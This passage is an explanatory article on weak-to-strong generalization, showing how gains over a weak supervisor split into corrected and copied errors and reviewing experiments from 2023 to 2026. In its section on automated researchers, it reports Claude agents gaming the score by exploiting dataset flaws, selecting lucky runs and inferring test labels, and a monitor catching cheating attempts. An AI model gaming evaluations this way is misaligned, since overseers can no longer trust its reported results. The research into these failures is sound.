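# When average accuracy rises but the supervisor's mistakes are copied

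## How an average gain divides into errors corrected and errors copied

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples. The labels may come from a doctor reading scans, a crowd worker, a hand-written rule or another model, and some of them are wrong whatever the source. The trained model still often scores higher than the source of its labels. For example, a model trained on the output of a crude keyword rule may classify film reviews more accurately than the rule does. When a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and reported experiments at OpenAI on language models up to GPT-4.

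A model can be more accurate on average than its supervisor without correcting every kind of mistake equally. It can correct most of the supervisor's mistakes and still repeat all those of one kind, such as misread sarcastic reviews or missed diagnoses in one group of patients. It can also make errors on cases the supervisor got right. The overall score combines these effects, and separating them takes a few definitions and some basic algebra.

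### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The supervisor, which many papers call the "teacher", is whoever or whatever supplies the training labels. The student is the model trained on those labels. A tester scores both against a reference label for each test case, the answer the tester takes as true. Reference labels can be wrong, but they count as correct in the arithmetic. The supervisor-error set is the set of test cases where the supervisor's answer differs from the reference label.

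Some supervisor errors are scattered and can't be predicted from the case, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Others are systematic and follow a pattern that a model can learn, as when a rule treats the word "horrible" as a complaint even in a fan's review of a horror film. A student may repeat a supervisor's mistake either because it learned the mistake from the labels (a copied error) or because the case is hard and it would have made the same mistake with perfect labels (a shared error). Separating the two requires a comparison with a model trained on other labels, because a count of repeated mistakes includes both.

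Burns and colleagues train such a model as a yardstick. They take the student's base model, train it on reference labels instead of the supervisor's, and call the resulting accuracy the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, then places the student on the scale between supervisor and ceiling:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

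A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches its ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that ends up worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for training two much better vision models. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 0.58. The larger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. The more accurate student has the lower PGR because PGR measures each student against its own ceiling. PGR is still the main measure in this line of research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise it.

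### The two parts of a gain

Let p be the supervisor's accuracy. Among the cases that the supervisor got right, the student also gets some share right; call that share the retention rate, k. Among the cases that the supervisor got wrong, the student gets a share c right, the correction rate. Every correct answer the student gives belongs to one pile or the other, so the student's accuracy is

A = pk + (1 − p)c

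and, after subtracting p from both sides, its gain over the supervisor is

A − p = (1 − p)c − p(1 − k)

The student corrects a supervisor's mistake in (1 − p)c of all cases and makes a new mistake of its own in p(1 − k) of them. Accuracy gains and PGR depend only on the difference between these two shares, and many pairs of shares have the same difference.

The identity is the law of total probability, and researchers in neighbouring fields have arrived at it using other names for the parts. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked language models each question twice, so that each model could revise its first answer. That first answer corresponds to the supervisor's answer here. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Llama3-8B and GLM4-9B both finished at 64.8%, but the final scores don't show how differently the two models revised their answers. Llama had kept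 86.0% of its correct first answers and repaired 29.8% of its wrong ones; GLM had kept 77.1% and repaired 45.5%.

Offsetting a one-point loss in retention (k) takes p/(1 − p) points of correction (c), so the more accurate the supervisor, the more correction is needed for each point lost. In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues prompted Llama to look for faults in its answers. Its correction rate on BoolQ more than doubled, to 62.3%, but retention fell to 54.6%. By the identity, accuracy after revision is about 57.5%, below the model's initial 62.3%, so a high correction rate alone does not show that revision helped.

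Even a low correction rate can overstate how much a model has improved. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared old and new versions of image classifiers. It called images that only the new version got right positive flips, and images that only the old version got right negative flips. Two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, each scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the flips divide equally, as the paper assumes, each copy "corrects" 5.2 of the other's 21.7 points of error, or about 24%, though neither had better labels or a better design. Part of any correction rate comes from this kind of random variation.

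### Three students with one score

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 film reviews, each either favourable or unfavourable. The supervisor labels 700 correctly. Of its 300 mistakes, 200 are scattered and 100 are systematic. The systematic mistakes are the set's 100 sarcastic reviews, all of which the supervisor labels by their literal meaning. The strong ceiling is 95%. Three students learn from the supervisor's labels.

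| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept, of 700 | 690 | 690 | 630 |
| Scattered errors corrected, of 200 | 180 | 90 | any split |
| Systematic errors corrected, of 100 | 0 | 90 | any split |
| All errors corrected, of 300 | 180 | 180 | 240 |
| Retention rate k | 98.6% | 98.6% | 90% |
| Correction rate c | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| PGR | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
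| Agreement with supervisor | 81% | 81% | 69% |

All three students gain 17 of a possible 25 points, so each has a PGR of 0.68. Student C corrects 60 more mistakes than Student A or Student B, but also makes 60 more new ones.

Agreement, the share of test cases on which student and supervisor give the same answer, shows this difference. On a task with two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Student A and the supervisor are both right on 690 cases and both wrong on 120, so they agree on 81%. For student C, the counts are 630 and 60, for an agreement of 69%.

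Two accurate classifiers often agree even if neither has learned from the other, because both are usually right, so the 81% agreement needs a baseline. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses one from earlier work on image classifiers, which adds the product of the two accuracies to the product of the two error rates. For accuracies of 70% and 87%, the sum is 0.609 + 0.039, or 64.8%. Student C is only about four points above this chance level, and Students A and B are about sixteen points above it. The baseline assumes that a student is 87% accurate on both the supervisor's mistakes and its successes. All three students fall short of 87% on the supervisor-error set, which could be because they copied some errors or because those 300 reviews were harder.

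Students A and B have the same accuracy, PGR, agreement, retention and correction rates, but Student A misreads every sarcastic review in the set and Student B misreads one in ten. Finding this difference requires dividing the supervisor-error set further and scoring the sarcastic reviews as a separate subset, or stratum. Student A's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the stratum where it does worst, is then 0%. But someone must first think to check for sarcasm. If the test set doesn't label sarcastic reviews, the failures go unnoticed within the ordinary classes "favourable" and "unfavourable". Researchers in medical imaging call this hidden stratification.

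A supervisor's average error also doesn't determine what kind of student the training will produce. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on which of the errors it can represent.

### Working out the correction rate from published averages

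Papers usually report p and A, and these alone leave the correction rate wide open. Retention cannot exceed 100%, so c must be at least (A − p)/(1 − p), and often little more than that follows. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen on labels from the far smaller GPT-2. On a science question set, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 77.9%, which means that the student corrected at least 37% of GPT-2's errors. On BoolQ it rose from 64.9% to 65.9%. There the floor is 3%, and the arithmetic would equally allow a student that corrected every single error and spoiled half of the supervisor's correct answers. (A variant of the training, which rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, brought the BoolQ score down to 62.2%, for a PGR of −0.11.)

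If a paper also reports agreement, g, and the task has only two answers, the uncertainty disappears. Two parties who are both wrong on a two-answer question have given the same answer, so agreement is

g = pk + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Accuracy was pk + (1 − p)c. Subtract one from the other and the retention term drops out:

A − g = (1 − p)(2c − 1)

c = 1/2 + (A − g) / (2(1 − p))

This gives 0.5 + 0.06/0.6, or 60%, for Student A and 0.5 + 0.18/0.6, or 80%, for Student C. Adding the two equations instead of subtracting them gives the retention rate, k = (A + g − (1 − p))/(2p).

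Agreement therefore falls below accuracy exactly when c exceeds one half, meaning the student corrects more of its supervisor's mistakes than it repeats. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of their most successful settings. More often, they compare agreement with the supervisor's accuracy, p, and take an excess as evidence that the student is imitating mistakes. The two comparisons can give opposite results, because agreement exceeds p whenever repeated mistakes outnumber new ones. Student A repeats 120 mistakes and adds 10, so its agreement is 81%, well above the supervisor's 70%, even though it corrects most of the supervisor's errors. Student C adds 70 new mistakes, which brings its agreement down to 69% despite the 60 it repeats. At 100% agreement, the student has reproduced its supervisor entirely, and PGR is 0.

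The formula also works within a single class of cases, where it can change how a published result is interpreted. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) used a keyword rule as supervisor for film reviews. The rule labelled a review favourable if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and unfavourable if the reverse was true. On unfavourable reviews the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On favourable reviews the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The paper concludes that the student corrected the supervisor only on the unfavourable class, which is correct for net error. It also reports that student and rule disagreed on 12% of the unfavourable reviews and 29% of the favourable ones. These figures give correction rates of roughly 86% and 41%, and retention rates of 97% and 77%. (Each published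 figure is the worst of five training runs, so the derived rates are approximate.) The student therefore did more than copy the rule on favourable reviews. It overruled the rule on more than a quarter of them, but the error rate barely moved because it corrected about 13 labels in every 100 and spoiled about 15.

The formula requires all three averages to come from the same test cases. Papers often plot a median across many datasets, which need not satisfy the formula. Small errors in A and g have a larger effect on c when the supervisor is more accurate. At p = 0.7, a one-point error in A − g shifts c by less than two points, while at p = 0.95 it shifts c by ten.

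When there are more than two possible answers, the student and supervisor can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives only an upper limit on c. Goel and colleagues describe the same problem with similarity measures that record only whether each model was right. Two models that are always wrong count as perfectly alike on such a measure, even if they give different wrong answers.

Separating corrected errors from copied ones requires reference labels. A tester can compute agreement with the supervisor without them, but agreement alone doesn't distinguish a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes from one that agrees because both are right. If the "reference" labels come from the supervisor, the tester would be reporting agreement as accuracy. The supervisor would score 100% by construction, and every correction would count against the student. Student C, which corrects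 the most mistakes, would come last with 69%.

### When the net gain is enough

For someone who only wants a better classifier, the split between corrected and copied errors does not matter if every error is equally harmful and cases in use come in the same proportions as cases in the test. The supervisor makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases and each of the three students makes 130, so under those conditions any student is an improvement on the supervisor and the three are interchangeable.

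Both conditions can easily fail. Suppose that misreading a sarcastic review does five times as much harm as any other mistake. Per thousand reviews, the supervisor's errors then do 700 units of harm, Student A's do 530, and Student B's do 170. Or suppose that all mistakes are equally harmful but sarcastic reviews grow from 10% of the cases to 30%, while accuracy on each kind of review stays the same. Student A's accuracy then drops from 87% to 68%, while Student B's rises slightly to 88%.

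Student A still beats the supervisor in both calculations, so that part of the objection holds. It has almost no new errors, and on sarcastic reviews it cannot do worse than a supervisor that gets them all wrong. Student C's advantage is less secure. With fixed rates k and c, a student outperforms its supervisor only while the supervisor's accuracy is below c/(1 − k + c), which is 88.9% for Student C. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for the level at which a model's accuracy settles when it repeatedly revises its answers. In a setting with easier cases, where the supervisor is right 95% of the time, Student C will score only 89.5% if its rates hold. Real rates also change with the setting, so a gain on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*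 (2026), a single training method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

When people rely on a system's predictions, some mistakes also do more harm than others, because a mistake does most damage where nobody is checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The example is hypothetical, but the researchers ran a game with the same structure. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, or could solve a case themselves for no reward. Halfway through, an update raised the system's accuracy from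 80% to 85% for some players. When the update introduced new kinds of error, these players did worse than those whose system had not changed, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Bansal and colleagues measure the danger with the retention rate, which they call a "compatibility score". When they retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 25 times as much data, its overall performance clearly improved, but it kept only 40% of the answers that the earlier version had got right.

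The split matters again if the supervisor keeps working and the student serves as a second opinion. Suppose a person reviews every case on which the two disagree and always settles it correctly. With Student A, the reviewer looks at 190 cases, and 120 of the supervisor's mistakes are missed because the student makes them too. With Student C, the reviewer looks at 310 cases, and 60 mistakes are missed.

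## Weak models supervising strong ones: GPT-4 in 2023, automated researchers in 2026

To find out which of a supervisor's mistakes a student repeats, a tester needs test cases with known answers. Burns and colleagues were interested in people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves, for instance by judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run. Nobody has the answers in that situation, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the more capable system, on tasks with known answers.

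### Small models in place of human supervisors

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. For each language task, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on the reference labels for half of the data. This supervisor then labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. Each label included the supervisor's confidence, such as "80% yes". Another copy of the larger model supplied the strong ceiling.

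The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes/no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores about 50%. They also used chess puzzles, in which the student had to name the best move. In a third task, reward modelling, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred, so the reference label is a person's opinion. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and OpenAI had collected these comparisons to train ChatGPT.

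Students outperformed their supervisors in virtually every combination of task and model size, but the size of the gain varied a great deal.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
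| Reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

A positive PGR does not show that the supervisor's labels helped. The models had seen chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without further training. In some cases, a large student trained on a much smaller supervisor's labels solved fewer puzzles than it had before. PGR does not show this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy, not over the student's own starting accuracy.

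Student models learned chess puzzles best from supervisors near their own size, so Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models. Each model labelled puzzles for the next larger one, from the smallest through two intermediate models to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising as students grew, whereas it had levelled off with a single supervisor. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

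In another of their chess experiments, all the training labels were correct, but the training puzzles were all easy. The resulting models beat the untrained ones on the test set as a whole. On difficult puzzles, those rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse. A student can therefore fail on one kind of case even when it has no wrong labels to copy.

### Signs of copying

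Ordinary training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so the student can outperform the supervisor only if it doesn't match those labels perfectly.

Burns and colleagues saw students move closer to matching their supervisors during training. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on the reference labels often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was most likely learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. It had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual examples can't explain the fall. When supervisor and student were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout.

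The researchers estimated the cost by comparing each student at the end of training with the same student at its peak. PGR was about 0.05 higher at the peak in reward modelling and 0.15 higher on language tasks. Finding the peak requires reference labels, which is why they call stopping there "cheating". A developer who has only the supervisor's labels could stop when the student best matches a held-out set of them, but on language tasks this still gave a PGR 0.10 below the peak. (The peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so these differences may be slightly too large.)

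The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the model copied some of its errors from the supervisor. It had answered more of the test correctly earlier in the run, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop.

Agreement between students and supervisors is harder to interpret. On all three kinds of task and at all model sizes, students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. This means only that the students repeated their supervisors' mistakes more often than they made mistakes where the supervisors were right, and they might have made some of the repeated mistakes without the supervisors' influence.

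The researchers then split the language-task results by whether the supervisor was right. On yes/no questions, this split gives the retention and correction rates directly.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" showed that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Overall agreement with the supervisor also fell as student size increased, but the trend was especially strong on examples the supervisor got wrong. Reward models followed a similar pattern, and overall agreement on chess puzzles also fell with student size. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the errors. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when they have relatively little training data.

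Larger models are usually more accurate whatever labels they learn from, so they would make fewer of these mistakes even with perfect training labels. This simpler explanation could account for part of the trend. Scoring the ceiling model on the same supervisor-error set would help separate the two explanations.

Burns and colleagues also used reference labels for a subset of the language tasks to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal activations. Probes on the original pretrained model had an average accuracy of 72%. Probes on a model that had first been trained by a weak supervisor reached 78%, noticeably better than that model's own answers. Training the whole model on reference labels gave 82%. Learning from flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, even though the student often gave the wrong one, so at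 least some of its mistakes were not due to missing information.

### Training the student to disagree

If students lose accuracy by fitting their supervisor's labels too closely, a training method could give them some credit for keeping their own answers. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual one here is cross-entropy (CE), which grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label. The new version adds a second term:

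loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

The rounded answer is the student's current prediction turned into a firm yes or no. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's answer and this rounded answer, with α as the weight on the rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 100%. With α at 0, the target is the supervisor's 20%. With α at 0.5, it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100%, or 60%. With α at 0.75, it is 80%, the same as the student's current prediction.

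Once α reaches 0.5, the blended target is never closer to the supervisor's answer than to the student's when the two disagree. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The supervisor's labels therefore had the most influence at the start, and the student's predictions had more later. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This balancing step requires knowing how common each answer is, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

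The student may also become more confident in its own mistakes. On the language tasks, the benefit outweighed this risk when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the new loss than with ordinary training, and on some datasets the new loss made little difference or reduced accuracy.

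The confidence loss helped partly because it lowered students' agreement with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong. Students therefore corrected more errors without giving up a similar share of correct answers. The few settings mentioned earlier in which agreement fell below the student's accuracy came from using this loss. It also reduced the accuracy students lost late in training. When the gap in model size was large, stopping at peak accuracy instead of using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop raised PGR by about 0.15 without the confidence loss and about 0.05 with it.

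Reward modelling also improved when Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred, before training it on the supervisor's labels. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even when they gave the ceiling model the same preparation. Adding the "cheating" stopping point brought PGR to about 0.3 to 0.4. The original figure of 0.1 was therefore partly a result of the training method.

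### A replication with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models. A Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) supervised a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The group used 25 datasets, including those from the original study and a few additions. On four of them, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above 0 on the other 21.

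This supports the claim that students commonly outperform their supervisors, but it adds little evidence about copied errors. EleutherAI did not split the results by whether the supervisor was right. It also measured performance as the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. The formula for c requires accuracies, so it cannot use this measure.

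The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but some of the differences were small, so the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. If the loss had no effect, results at least this favourable would occur about 8% or 13.5% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The group had expected a small effect because Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of roughly this size.

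EleutherAI tried several other ways to reduce the influence of the supervisor's errors. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve performance. In another, the group used a probe to find the training labels that fitted the student's internal activations worst, and usually removed the worst 10%. This also did poorly compared with ordinary training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already extract nearly everything these models know about the tasks. If so, many of the remaining errors are shared errors, but testing that would require the missing split.

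### Claude agents try to raise PGR

In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to find better training methods. Each agent could propose a method, write the code and run experiments in its own computing environment. The agents shared their findings and received a PGR score whenever they submitted a student's predictions. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

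The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. It closely resembled the 2023 reward modelling task, on which PGR had been about 0.1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. The test set included comparisons from the same sources as the training data and from other sources.

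One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, estimates where the supervisor's labels are unreliable. Its PGR was 0.78. It works in four steps:

1. The student's base model, before any training on the task, compares each pair of replies. It does so with several differently worded prompts and with the replies in both orders, which gives an initial probability that each reply is better.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example. It uses the supervisor's confidence, the strength and consistency of the base model's preference, and whether the two agree.
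3. Bayes' rule combines the initial probability with the supervisor's label, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.
4. The student trains on the combined labels. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and the process repeats for two rounds.

For example, suppose that the base model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on examples of this kind, whichever reply is better, the probability for A becomes

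(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

and the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives A only 21%, and the supervisor's choice stands.

This method can correct systematic errors as well as scattered ones, because the estimated error rate depends on the example. But it uses no reference labels during training, so it can identify an unreliable kind of example only through signs such as low confidence or disagreement with the base model. Where the supervisor and the base model confidently make the same mistake, the method will treat the mistake as a reliable label.

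Another method, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75 and may be more vulnerable to systematic errors. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data. An example scores well if a simple classifier can predict its label from that representation and similar examples have the same label. The filter should often remove scattered mistakes, because their labels tend to differ from those of similar examples. But if the supervisor mislabels a whole group of similar examples, those labels will look consistent with one another and may well pass the filter. The overall PGR doesn't show whether this happened.

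### Transfer, scale and gaming

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking whether programs were correct. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method did well on mathematics and closed about half the gap on coding, which was still double what the human-tuned baseline achieved. The second closed 75% of the gap on mathematics but, according to Anthropic, made the results worse on coding. It relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

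The researchers also tried EM Posterior on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which replies people found helpful. The best version improved the test score by 0.5 percentage points, within the range of random variation. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help, since they tried only one. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective method", but the full account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, well below the best.)

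Some of the agents' high scores came from gaming the test. They found accidental regularities in the mathematics and coding data that revealed the right answers, and ways to check programs without using the supervisor or the student's judgement. Unlimited submissions also let them pick out lucky training runs and work out some of the test labels from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tactics. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

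Gaming limits what PGR can show about copied errors. A student that learns the answers from a flaw in the dataset will repeat few of its supervisor's mistakes without learning to overcome bad supervision. On mathematics and coding, some of these shortcuts also worked on test data from different sources, so testing on that data did not expose them. The repeated submissions also make the PGR of 0.97 less reliable, because the agents were in effect using the test set to choose their methods. Transfer to other tasks is better evidence that the best method does something useful, although the results there were lower.

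If the 0.97 is accurate, it leaves little room for copied errors overall. Suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time and the ceiling is 85%. A student with a PGR of 0.97 scores 84.4%, so it makes only six more mistakes per thousand cases than the ceiling model. It could have copied more than six errors only if it also got some cases right that the ceiling model gets wrong. At a PGR of 0.47, the student makes 106 more mistakes per thousand than the ceiling model. In either case, the extra mistakes could be spread evenly or concentrated in one small group.

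Neither Wen and colleagues nor Anthropic's summary reports accuracy on the supervisor-error set or agreement between student and supervisor. Every task in the study has two possible answers, so the agreement rate and the student's and supervisor's accuracies would have been enough to calculate the correction rate. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the study's code documentation, describes PGR as the measure of success and mentions no split by supervisor correctness.

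### The follow-up on safety benchmarks

The August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), does not fill this gap because it studied a different problem. In it, Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Most of the agents' methods built training data from the target model's own outputs. There was no separate weak supervisor whose labels the researchers could divide into right and wrong.

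Their scoring did prevent an agent from making up for a complete failure on one benchmark with large gains on others. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0. The score within each benchmark is still an average, so it can hide a group of cases that did not improve.

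Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Cheating was less common than the earlier study might suggest. A monitoring model found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, and most of these were agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

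The study also shows that new errors can accompany a gain. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they checked with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because the test was so small that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points or more would reliably have counted as a clear loss. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that the model's abilities are unchanged.

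One experiment was closer to weak-to-strong supervision. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's safety score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. These scores came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show whether Opus learned any mistakes from Sonnet's data.

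Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. In harder cases, people may have to judge the research themselves, and their mistakes would then affect the score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such tasks could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the AI agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

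### Would human errors be easier to copy?

The weak-to-strong experiments used small models as supervisors, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may understate how much models would copy the mistakes of human supervisors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable preparation for predicting a small language model's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, but this may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

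The tasks may also have been unusually favourable. The pretraining data probably included similar science questions and discussions, so it may have contained much of what the large models needed to answer correctly. If people supervise a future model on problems that no human can solve, the model will have fewer correct answers to draw on.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of the first concern by making the supervisor's answer very easy to copy. In both training and testing, they added a sentence to every question that stated whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct and asked for the student's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although students trained with the confidence loss still made substantial gains on several tasks. A real student would have to predict its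 supervisor's answer instead of reading it in the question, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, the same large models can lose almost all of their advantage over a supervisor when its answers are easy enough to copy.

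## Which errors a student keeps: a linear model and a synthetic test

A student can copy a supervisor's mistake only if its own model can reproduce the pattern behind the mistake. Li and Cai derive an exact form of this idea for a simple student that predicts a number, such as a risk score, by adding up weighted features of each case. Training changes the weights but not the features.

### What the student can represent

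Let f be the target function, which gives the correct score for every case. The supervisor's scores are g = f + e, where its error e can differ from case to case. Let ‖e‖² be the average squared error over all cases.

The student can produce only the weighted sums of its features. Call this set S. With squared error as the loss and unlimited data, training leads to the function in S that is closest to g, which mathematicians call the projection of g onto S. The projection splits the supervisor's error into a part that lies in S, written Pe, and a remainder that no choice of weights can reproduce, written Qe. It splits the target into Pf and Qf in the same way. The student ends up with Pf + Pe, which gives:

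supervisor's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's squared error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

The student's shared error is ‖Qf‖², the squared error it would have even with perfect labels, because it cannot represent that part of the target. Its copied error is ‖Pe‖². In this model, the student's total squared error is the sum of the two. The student beats its supervisor when the error it filters out is larger than the part of the target it cannot represent.

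For a two-dimensional example, suppose cases differ in two independent ways, u and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct score is 3u. The student's only feature is u, which is enough to represent the target exactly, so ‖Qf‖² is 0. An error of (2,1) means the supervisor's score is off by 2u + v.

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Error | (2,1) | (1,2) |
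| Supervisor's scores | 5u + v | 4u + 2v |
| Supervisor's squared error | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Student's scores | 5u | 4u |
| Student's squared error | 4 | 1 |
| PGR, using squared errors | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, each off by 3 on half the cases and by 1 on the other half. The second supervisor's student is off by 1 everywhere. The first supervisor's student is off by 2 everywhere, so it does better than its supervisor on half the cases and worse on the other half, but the average shows only the net improvement.

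A less accurate supervisor can be the better choice. A supervisor with an error of (1,3) has a squared error of 10, but its student has a squared error of only 1. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

If the student cannot fit part of the target, it may do worse than its supervisor. In the earlier example from Li and Cai, ‖Qf‖² is 2, which is why the student does worse than its supervisors in one of the two cases.

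Ignoring a relevant feature is also an error. Suppose the correct score is 3u + z, where z is another feature the student has, but the supervisor ignores z and answers 3u. The supervisor's error is −z, which lies in S, so the student copies it in full. In the same way, a student that could recognise sarcasm may learn from the supervisor's labels to ignore it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models that learn from a limited number of examples, one at a time. In these models, the student inherits the supervisor's error in full along the directions it has learned and suppresses it along the others, while the supervisor's blind spots remain as a bias.

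### What a few clean labels add

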